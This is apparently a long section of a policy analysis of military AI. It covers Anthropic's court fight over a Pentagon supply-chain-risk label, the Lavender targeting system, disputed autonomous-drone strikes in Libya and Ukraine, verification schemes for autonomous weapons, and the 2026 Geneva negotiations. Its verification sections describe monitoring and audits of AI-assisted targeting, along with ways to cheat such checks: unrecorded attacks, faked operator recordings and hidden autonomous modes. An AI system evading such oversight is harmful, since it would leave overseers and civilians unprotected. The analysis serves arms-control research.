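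Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here." But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

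On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the person's motives do not matter. The law in the California case instead refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage a system.

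Lin considered the model that the Pentagon already has, which Anthropic cannot change, while the appeals court considered the next version, which Anthropic will train and the Pentagon will eventually need. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Testing each new version before use would reduce that risk, but if a version failed, the Pentagon might have to do without it.

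On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems.

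### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. The extract OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the model for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to the existing rules, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to choose each target and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

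OpenAI put more weight on technical limits. It would run the model only on cloud servers, keep its own safety software in place and involve engineers with security clearances. It argued that a model confined to the cloud could not run aboard a weapon. But software at a headquarters can choose targets and send them to a weapon elsewhere. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

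Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, according to Axios. To defend one of Musk's data centres in an unrelated lawsuit, the government disclosed that the military had used xAI's model, Grok, in strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should hold a veto. It also argues that a commander under attack could not reasonably wait for a company to answer the phone. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's two limits. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond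 its usage policy.

Anthropic argues that it knows how its models fail and should not sell them for work they cannot do safely. It also argues that the law has not caught up with AI, so AI surveillance can be lawful and still threaten basic liberties.

Anthropic's strongest argument is about reliability. A manufacturer can refuse to sell an engine for an aircraft it was not built for, and tests can show when the engine is ready. Anthropic has a weaker claim to decide whether a democracy should have autonomous weapons at all, and Amodei did not assert that right. The Pentagon is right that public officials should have the final say, but restricting the military to "lawful" use is a weak limit when no American law bans autonomous weapons.

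Competition also weakens any limit that only one company sets. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Congress could set the same limits for all suppliers, which would also answer the Pentagon's objection to vetoes by private companies.

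### Lavender

The most detailed public account of how soldiers use targeting software comes from Israel. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

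The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify or predict who is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. In a recorded lecture from 2023, however, an officer from Unit 8200 described using machine learning to find people who resembled known militants, which makes the denial harder to accept. But the six officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot tell whether their experience was typical.

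These officers could describe habits that an official account might leave out, such as how long they looked at each name. The reporting on Minab relies mostly on officials describing an investigation. Investigators can reconstruct a single strike from records, but their superiors decide whether anyone else reads their findings. In both countries, the military can truthfully say that a person made the decision, even if that person did little more than approve what the software proposed.

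### Checks that could work in secret

Classification does not rule out oversight, but it limits who can carry it out. The table compares four kinds of check.

| Check | Who could see the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage limit in a contract | Military users | The company cannot see a breach |
| Test of the human approval step before use | Pentagon testers and cleared company staff | Users may approve targets too quickly in a real war |
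| Audit of prompts, risk scores and approval times | Inspectors general, government auditors and congressional committees | The military may not keep the records |
| Report after a harmful incident | Congress, cleared company staff and later the public | The military decides what to report and when |

Audits look the most promising, because some of the records already exist. The government can read Claude Gov's stored risk scores, so a cleared auditor could use them to sample the riskiest prompts without showing those prompts to Anthropic. Auditors could also measure how long officers spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one. If officers approved nearly everything within seconds, they would be providing little real review, and Congress could publish that finding without revealing any targets. Technical records of who ordered an attack would make such audits more reliable.

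Companies could also learn more. Because Anthropic had a top secret clearance, the Pentagon could have told a few of the company's cleared employees what Claude did at Minab, if it decided they needed to know. Those employees could then have looked for the same fault in other versions of the model, even if they could not discuss it with most of their colleagues.

A duty to report incidents to Congress would have to cover targeting software explicitly. The reporting rule in the 2026 defence bill applies to autonomous weapons, so it would probably not cover the Minab attack if a person approved it. The law could also set a deadline for a public summary. An army may need to hide how its software recognises a base, but that does not justify delaying a nearly finished report until after an election.

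Suppliers would also need protection when they ask questions. In his memo, Michael cited an executive's question about a military operation as evidence that Anthropic was a risk to national security, so other companies may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

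## The Libyan drone reports and ways to check a weapon's autonomy

In Libya, six years before the strike on the school in Minab, outsiders could not tell whether a person had chosen the targets at all, let alone how carefully, which was the question in Minab. The Turkish-backed Government of National Accord in Tripoli was fighting forces led by Khalifa Haftar. In March 2021 the experts who monitored the arms embargo on Libya for the UN Security Council reported that the government's side had used autonomous weapons. Several news outlets concluded that machines might have hunted people down on their own for the first time.

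### What the UN panel wrote

The claim takes up a few lines of a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The Panel wrote that during the government's offensive of spring 2020, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the autonomous systems had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and weapon, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

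The Kargu-2 is a Turkish drone with four rotors. It weighs about seven kilograms, carries an explosive charge and destroys itself by diving into its target.

The Panel's wording fits two kinds of attack. In one, an operator marks a lorry on a screen and orders the attack, and the drone follows the lorry with its camera even if the radio link fails. In the other, the operator sends the drone towards a road to look for lorries by itself. Only the second drone is an autonomous weapon, but neither needs a data link at the end of the attack. The word "find" suggests the second kind, but the Panel did not describe any specific attack of that kind with a date, place or victim. The "or" in its first sentence also leaves it unclear which weapons attacked whom.

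The Panel used the phrase "significant casualties" to refer to the Pantsir air defence systems of Haftar's forces, but an article from The Verge applied it to his forces in general. Rešlová reprints that article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the Red Cross. The Panel did not state that an autonomous drone had killed anyone.

The Panel also gave little evidence. For its account of the fighting as a whole, it listed confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, its own research and comments on social media, but it gave no separate source for the sentence about programming. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic. In a table of arms transfers, the Panel recorded that it had identified the delivery of the drone on 27 May 2020 and that Turkey was responsible. Live Science's *AI drone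 may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reported that someone had found the remains of a Kargu-2 in the country. Wreckage is good evidence that Turkey broke the embargo, but the wreckage of a Kargu-2 does not show whether a person or the drone's software chose the target.

### The denials

STM, the state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, rejected the claim. According to EurAsian Times, its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel at any time before the drone strikes. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, also denied the claim. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he is quoted as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, which left "no possibility" of such an attack.

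Demir was describing the rules of the Turkish forces, and it is unclear whether Turks or Libyans launched the drones. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that Demir accepted that Turkish drones could carry the technology. STM had advertised software on the Kargu-2 that could recognise and attack vehicles and people, although its promotional videos showed an operator selecting the target first. STM (2025) later released footage in which six Kargus find a mock vehicle and a group of personnel and divide the targets among themselves. This footage is weak evidence of what the drones in Libya could do five years earlier.

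*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that manufacturers exaggerate their artificial intelligence to sell it and that armies using it have reasons to deny it. It concludes that it is impossible to tell whether the drones crossed the threshold of autonomy. If they only locked onto targets and tracked them, they resembled heat-seeking missiles, which armies have used for decades.

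To settle the matter, an investigator would have needed the software from a recovered drone, the settings for its last flight, the operator's control unit or testimony from someone who had launched it. The Panel published none of this evidence. Jack McDonald of King's College London told The Verge that it was also hard to attribute any death to one weapon, because rockets and howitzers had fired in the same battle.

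The Panel's table also lists a Harpy, the Israeli drone that finds and destroys radars by itself. An autonomous weapon may therefore have reached Libya even if an operator controlled every Kargu-2. The Kargu-2 caused more alarm because it recognises targets with a camera. Kallenborn told The Verge that a child in the street does not carry a powerful radar, but that image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

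### Better evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced more detailed claims. In 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that two years earlier, in a test, Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front with no human control over their attacks. Human-piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware. This is a direct statement from someone in the industry, and it describes a breach of Ukraine's own rules, which SOFX says require a person to verify the target before a strike. But Kokhanovskyy sells drones and wants that restriction lifted. The defence ministry did not comment, and the deaths were inferred from the later inspection.

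Firstpost, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position at night and decided among themselves when to strike. Their operators had given them a target zone. If that zone contained only one position, the operators had in effect chosen the target and left only the timing to the drones.

The strongest case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a drone hit a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that hit the station flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, and its software ran on a small Nvidia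 computer. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believed these were the first people killed by a Russian weapon with no human in the loop.

The missing antennas are much better evidence than anything the UN panel published, because they rule out an operator during the flight. But someone could still have chosen the petrol station before launch and stored its position or picture in the drone. A drone can also use a camera and a computer only to navigate. To exclude a stored target, investigators would need to read the software or see the drones respond to something nobody could have known in advance. There is some evidence of that kind for another Russian drone, the V2U. According to Mathrubhumi, analysts at CSIS found that it too lacked the parts for operator control, and observers had reported it selecting targets independently.

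Kallenborn thinks investigators should look for such clues systematically, since Russia and Ukraine have fielded more than a million drones and lose them constantly. A drone probably acted autonomously if it cannot receive commands, reacts faster than any person could, or belongs to a group of hundreds that adapts to events. Large numbers alone are weaker evidence, because an army can program hundreds of drones to follow fixed routes. Flight logs and intercepted orders could also help. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a drone with an antenna might still have operated without using it. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that a drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video, so the army that launched it can more easily deny what happened.

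### Why counting drones does not help

Inspectors can count missiles of a banned type because the type does not change, but a drone's owner can change its category by changing its software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a paper for a group of scientists who campaign for limits on military robots, Gubrud and Altmann consider drones that already find, track and rank targets but wait for a person's command to attack. They write that making such a drone fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

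Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that even if inspectors read the software, an army could upload a different version as soon as they left. Few armies would let inspectors read it anyway, for the same reasons the Soviet Union and the United States refused other inspections. Altmann therefore considers it virtually impossible to prove in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously.

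Inspectors might look instead for the special chips that run AI software quickly. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a study for a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests this as a first check because looking at a circuit board gives away fewer secrets than reading code. The check would work best on large, fast aircraft that have to process a lot of data, since small drones may manage with an ordinary processor. Kallenborn trusts the method more and regards a missing AI chip as strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous, but Mittelsteadt's caution seems wiser for a seven-kilogram quadcopter. Finding a chip proves little, because a remotely controlled drone may use one to keep a chosen target in view.

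### Limits on size and payload

A treaty could avoid the question of autonomy by regulating only features that inspectors can see. The simplest version would ban all armed uncrewed vehicles. Inspectors would look for bomb bays, guns and missile attachment points under the wings, and they could watch military exercises. European states accepted such visits under the treaty that limited their conventional forces after the Cold War. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, according to Altmann, and they will not give them up soon.

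A narrower treaty could cap the weight or explosive load of uncrewed weapons. Inspectors can weigh an aircraft without learning how its software works, and the cap would limit the damage any one drone could do if its software went wrong. But it would also restrict large remotely controlled drones, which many armies regard as essential, while still allowing the small ones that have prompted most of the reports. Almost any limit would permit the Kargu-2, and an army that launches hundreds of small drones does not need a large one. Payload is also easy to change on a drone that accepts different warheads.

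Altmann would use visible features as a supporting check. States would exchange photographs of their remotely controlled weapons, as European states do for major conventional weapons, and declare the size of each type. Inspectors would then know which machines the rules cover and would have reason to ask questions if an unfamiliar type appeared on the battlefield.

### Inspecting only the trigger

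Mittelsteadt's main proposal is to inspect much less of the software. A military drone has subsystems for navigation, communication, fuel, sensors and weapons, each with its own programs. An inspector checking whether the drone can attack without human involvement does not need to read the fuel software.

The state would divide the drone into two kinds of zone. Most of it, including the operating system and any secret software, would be a quarantine zone. Inspectors could not enter this zone and would assume that AI controls everything inside. The subsystem that releases weapons would be a verification zone, where inspectors could read the code and trace every command to its source. The drone passes if commands to fire can come only from a source that inspectors can trace to a human operator, and fails if any can come from the quarantine zone, because AI might be giving them.

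To make this practical, designers would put a small program called a checkpoint between the zones. All commands to the weapon would pass through it, so inspectors could focus on a short, fairly simple piece of code. The checkpoint could also filter commands by type. For example, it might let the navigation software send a target's coordinates but block it from sending an order to fire. In some designs the zones could be physically separate, with no wire between the AI and the weapon.

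Suppose a drone carries a missile and its recognition software finds a tank. The software sends the tank's position through the checkpoint, and the missile prepares to launch. It does not launch until the checkpoint receives a coded order from the operator's console. An inspector can confirm this without learning how the drone recognised the tank.

Existing weapons are seldom built this way, as Mittelsteadt admits, and their subsystems may be too closely connected to separate. New designs could take years, and the bottleneck might slow the weapon or help hackers who learn how it works. Drones like the Kargu-2 attack by flying into a target, so their steering is part of the weapon. A checkpoint could guard the fuse, arming the charge only after a human order, but the order would have to reach the drone shortly before impact, when enemy jamming is often worst. Inspectors would also have to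 examine the console, because a coded order proves only that the console sent it, and a program on the console could send orders automatically.

### A fingerprint for software

Even a perfect inspection of the trigger could be out of date the next day. Mittelsteadt proposes detecting later changes with a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length that is calculated from a digital file and serves as its fingerprint. The common hash function SHA-256 turns the Book of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words in the King James Version, into 64 characters that begin 675d7731.

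The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, and finding a second file with the same hash would take impossibly long with any known method. An inspector can therefore keep the hash of a program without keeping the program. If the hash is different on the next visit, someone has changed the code.

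This works well for code that rarely changes. An army that improves its recognition software every month would produce a new hash every month, and inspectors could not tell whether an update had improved the tank detector or added a hidden autonomous mode. It would be better to hash only the checkpoint, which should rarely need updating. Inspectors would also need their own trusted device to read the drone's memory, because altered software could report the old hash while running a new program.

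Mittelsteadt considers a sensor that would stay on the drone between inspections. Electronic circuits give off faint radio waves as they work, and the sensor would learn the normal pattern and report anything unfamiliar. Researchers funded by the US military have detected malicious software this way more than 99 percent of the time. But a drone in combat flies near radars and jammers, and nobody knows how often their signals would set off false alarms.

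### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 to stop asking what a weapon could do and to check what it had done. Their treaty would require a responsible person to select the target and order the attack each time. Armies would record every attack and keep the recordings, but deposit a hash of each one with an international inspectorate. In outline, the scheme has five steps:

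1. An operator orders an attack. The console saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device on the console calculates a hash of this recording and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design is public.
3. A second glass box on the weapon notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the weapon's own data. The console sends its hash to the weapon over the radio link straight after the attack.
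4. Inspectors collect the hashes during visits or over a secure connection. The state keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the inspectors ask to see some of the recordings.

If $r$ is the original recording and $H$ is the hash function, the state deposits $H(r)$. When it later hands over a recording $r'$, the inspectors calculate the hash themselves and check that

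$$H(r') = H(r)$$

If the two match, nobody has altered the recording since the day of the attack. Before that comparison, the inspectors hold only a meaningless string, so a spy who stole their whole database would learn almost nothing except the times of attacks.

The times provide a second check. If the console recorded the order at 14:03:07 and the weapon fired at 14:03:09, the order could have caused the shot. If the weapon fired first, someone produced the order afterwards. The clocks must be accurate, because an error of a few seconds could cast suspicion on an attack that was ordered beforehand or hide one that wasn't. The console's hash in the weapon's glass box is evidence that the console and the weapon were in contact.

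Gubrud and Altmann want states to be able to reveal only part of a recording, but a single hash of the whole file doesn't allow this, because inspectors need the entire file to recalculate it. An army could instead split the recording into pieces, such as the video, the order and the operator's identity. It would add a long random number to each piece, hash each piece separately, and deposit a hash of the list of hashes. It could then reveal the order and show only the hash of the operator's identity. Without the random number, an enemy with a list of officers could hash every name and see which one matched.

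A weapon that destroys itself also destroys its glass box. Altmann suggests that such a drone should send its data to the control station just before it strikes, and that the station should calculate both hashes. This weakens the scheme, because the two records no longer come from separate places. The weakness is serious because so many of the drones in use destroy themselves when they strike.

### How many records to open

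Inspectors could not study every attack in a large war. Suppose an army has deposited 1,000 records, 10 of which show attacks that broke the rule, and the inspectors open 100 at random. They miss all 10 only if every record they open comes from the other 990. The chance of finding at least one is

$$1-\frac{\binom{990}{100}}{\binom{1000}{100}} \approx 0.65$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick 100 lawful records divided by the number of ways to pick any 100. A rough calculation gives almost the same answer. Each offending record has a 90 percent chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all ten is about $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35.

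| Attacks that broke the rule, out of 1,000 | 50 opened | 100 opened | 200 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| 50 | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |

Sampling would be much better at finding repeated violations than a single one. The inspectors would have to open about 260 records to have a 95 percent chance of catching one of the 10. But if the army behaved the same way for three years and they opened 100 out of 1,000 records each year, they would have a 96 percent chance of catching it at least once.

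These figures assume that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. If they recognise only half, they have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10 violations by opening 100 records. They can improve their chances by choosing some records that look suspicious. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could direct.

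### Three ways to cheat

An army that wanted to hide an autonomous attack would probably not record it, so checking a random sample of records would not reveal it. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely controlled weapon and let inspectors check each one's glass box. Designers could also include the previous record's hash in each new record, so that inspectors could tell if one had been deleted. Neither measure would reveal a drone that the army had never registered.

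To find attacks missing from an army's records, inspectors would have to start with evidence from the battlefield, such as wreckage, witnesses and videos, then ask the army for the matching records. If the army had left out a tenth of its attacks and the inspectors had independent evidence of 30 typical ones, they would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one with no record. They would first have to establish whose drone carried out each attack, which is difficult when both sides use similar parts. A record might also be missing for an innocent reason, such as an enemy shell destroying the console that stored it. Sending each record's hash to a server immediately would make that excuse harder to use.

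A second way to cheat is to make a false recording, since the hash proves only that nobody changed the recording later. A program could press the button, and software can now produce a convincing video of a pair of hands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They want the weapon to work only with physical keys carried by operators and commanders. Inspectors could then compare records and might notice that one operator's key was used to order attacks from two places at once, or 40 attacks in a minute. A careful cheat would avoid such mistakes, but would need many people to keep the secret.

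The third problem is that an operator may approve whatever the software suggests. One Israeli officer described doing this with Lavender, after spending about 20 seconds on each target. The record would be complete and genuine, and the weapon would count as remotely controlled. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to be able to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. Armies would be unlikely to accept this standard because it would rule out much of the targeting software they now use.

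Under a weaker standard, inspectors could use the recordings to check how long operators took to approve suggestions and how often they rejected them, as auditors could for targeting software. Operators could easily meet a minimum time by waiting, but 500 approvals in a row would be hard to explain.

### The sceptics' case

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, called arms control for weapons with AI "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended research into how to verify it. Sceptics can point out that attack records cover only past attacks. A state could obey the rule for years while keeping an autonomous mode ready to switch on at the start of a major war. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, held that verification should detect a serious violation in time to keep the violator from benefiting. Inspectors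 who open records months later would fail that test if the war lasted a few weeks.

Gubrud and Altmann accept that states might prepare such a mode secretly, but they argue that a powerful one would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. This argument is more convincing for swarms meant to attack warships or missile launchers than for a small drone that looks for lorries. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves. Gubrud and Altmann admit that the treaty might need stronger measures for weapons that could upset the balance between major powers.

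Jamming gives armies a military reason to reject the scheme. Drones that don't need a radio link are useful because an enemy can't jam them, and an army that required a human order for each attack would lose some drones that an autonomous force would not. Both armies in Ukraine use drones controlled through long fibre-optic cables, which solve this problem for some short flights. Where cables don't work, obeying the rule would put an army at some disadvantage in every battle, so a state would want good evidence that its enemy was obeying it too.

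Cost is a smaller objection. Altmann argues that armies already record remotely controlled attacks and that the additional software is cheap. The hashes of a million attacks would take up about 32 megabytes. A tamper-resistant device would add proportionally more to the price of a disposable drone than to that of a large aircraft.

Altmann sees political will as the main obstacle. A government that attacks civilians has little reason to hand over the recordings, and armed groups would never sign the treaty. But states already observe some bans that nobody verifies, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. A record-keeping scheme that catches only some violations would still make cheating riskier. It would also help states that had done nothing wrong to show it. If the Kargu-2s in Libya had produced such records, and an operator had pressed the button each time, as STM says,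 Turkey could have opened a few of the records to answer the UN panel.

States could start with a voluntary version, in which a trusted intermediary holds the hashes and confirms that a recording is genuine when a government chooses to release it. Much of the engineering remains to be done. In 2024 Altmann still listed as future work a systematic study of how to cheat the scheme, along with rules for self-destructing drones and for defensive guns that fire automatically. Researchers could begin with simulations, but tests on real weapons would need governments' help, as when Britain and Norway worked together on ways to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads.

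## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

Gubrud and Altmann designed their attack records for a treaty that does not yet exist. Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to draft a document but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

### A convention that any member can block

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its members, now 128, add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The five protocols cover subjects such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each binds only the states that join it.

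The members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. This keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, which Japan and South Korea consider essential, but it also lets those powers veto limits on their own weapons.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held more such meetings until 2016, when they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over the next three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

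Outside pressure grew over the same period. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had jointly called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. In September 2025, 42 states declared in a joint statement that the rolling text was a good enough basis for negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes the statement as a highlight of that session.

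The group's last scheduled day was Friday 4 September 2026. That evening the chair, Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its official end. AFP reported that the Dutch government announced the agreement on Saturday, before the text was public.

### What states would have to reveal

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have required states to reveal almost nothing. Under it, before deploying an autonomous weapon, a state should carry out a legal review, test the weapon in realistic conditions and train its operators. The draft also encourages states to exchange their practices voluntarily, taking national security and commercial secrecy into account. A government could therefore explain how its lawyers organise a review without naming any weapon they had reviewed.

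The draft also requires states to have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting possible violations of the laws of war. A government could meet this requirement without publishing its investigations. The draft does not provide for inspections, require states to declare which weapons they own, or set out a procedure for complaining about another state.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, already requires its parties to conduct legal reviews of whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. But the United States and Turkey, among others, have not joined that treaty. The December draft recommended that every state conduct legal reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous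 weapons, asked the group to delete those words because the coalition wanted the draft's recommendations to become obligations.

Turkey took the opposite position on 4 September. By then the draft used "must" for legal reviews, and Turkey said this bound each country only as far as existing law already did. According to a UN transcript, it added that the report does not oblige states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. No published draft had required any of this, so Turkey was apparently guarding against later interpretations. It had an interest in doing so, since a Turkish state-owned company makes the Kargu-2 drone. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

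The United States was more positive about exchanging information, provided it was voluntary. At a preparatory meeting later in September, its delegate recommended that states share how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and called this a confidence-building and transparency measure. A government could learn from such exchanges that another has a working review procedure, but not whether that procedure has ever rejected a weapon.

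### What changed by September

The table compares the December draft with the final report, as delegates and news reports described it.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a new weapon | States "should" carry one out | States "must", which Turkey reads as covering existing duties only |
| Review after a significant modification | States "should" carry one out | No agreement |
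| Making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Paragraph removed |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No specific prohibition |
| Limits on targets, duration and area | Recommended | Recommended |

The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records the chair explaining why he deleted an entire paragraph. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph had covered manufacturing.

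Other cuts came later. On 3 September Armenia still welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability. A week later Brazil complained that references to reliability, predictability and traceability had been removed, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. Austria blamed important last-minute changes on "a few delegations", which it did not name. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian negotiators had removed a number of safeguards. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) notes that the newspaper relied on three sources familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen.

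The loss of traceability matters most for checking compliance after an attack. A duty to make attacks traceable could have led armies to keep records of who ordered what, even if no inspector had a right to see them. The lack of agreement on reviewing modified weapons may be even more serious, because an army can make a remotely controlled drone autonomous by changing its software. France and the United States listed such reviews among the subjects that needed more work. In the meantime, a state could argue that it had already reviewed the drone and did not have to review it again.

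France's delegate also listed "verification measures" among the report's contents, according to the English transcript. The phrase probably refers to states' reviews and tests of their own weapons, since no other delegate at the meeting mentioned inspections.

### A definition based on capability

The group's most useful result was an agreed description of an autonomous weapon, which governments had failed to produce for a decade. Some delegations had wanted the description to depend on what a weapon was designed to do or on its primary function. Ireland objected that "designed to" would create a loophole, and the group did not adopt the proposals. Before the group approved the report, in den Bosch stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the entire definition and that neither a weapon's purpose nor its primary function matters.

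Under the Geneva definition, a drone with an optional autonomous mode counts as autonomous from the day it can choose its own targets. The owner could avoid that classification under a definition based on purpose by declaring that nobody meant to use the mode, as an American developer might do under Directive 3000.09. Because the Geneva definition does not allow this, the state should review and test the autonomous mode before deploying the drone at all, even if it expects operators to order every attack.

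An exception for targets chosen by people caused more argument. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the definition does not cover cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the timing. The exception is meant to leave out weapons such as homing missiles, but Ireland and Brazil feared that it would leave out too much, because a weapon that searches for hours may find a very different scene from the one its operator saw.

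Delegates also argued over whether to write "a specific group of targets" or "a group of specific targets". In another UN transcript, Bangladesh said that under the first wording, a person might choose only a category and leave the weapon to pick individual targets within it. The group kept the first wording, but the chair recorded that it means a group that people have identified, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects among them, the weapon is autonomous. The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction between one formation of enemy tanks and all tanks of one model.

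A state might argue that the exception also covers a drone with a switch whenever an operator picks the target. The chair's statement makes this argument difficult, because he said that capability also governs how a weapon engages its targets. But his explanation is not part of the text, and the group agreed that the definition could change later. Colombia wanted future talks to build on his explanation as well as on the report.

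The definition leaves open whether "capable" covers software that an owner could install later. A camera drone that lacks the software to choose targets may receive it by radio the next day. Counting anything an owner could install would make a great many armed drones autonomous weapons, while counting only what is installed now would let the owner delete the software before an inspection. The definition is still easier to apply than one based on purpose, because a single attack that no operator could have ordered would prove the capability, whereas proving what the designers intended would require their files.

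### Where governments stand

The United States and Russia both currently oppose a binding treaty. In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used it properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia likewise sees humanitarian advantages in autonomous weapons and finds the case for new restrictions unconvincing. It accepts that people must control these weapons, but wants each state to decide how, and wants the expert group to remain a place for discussion.

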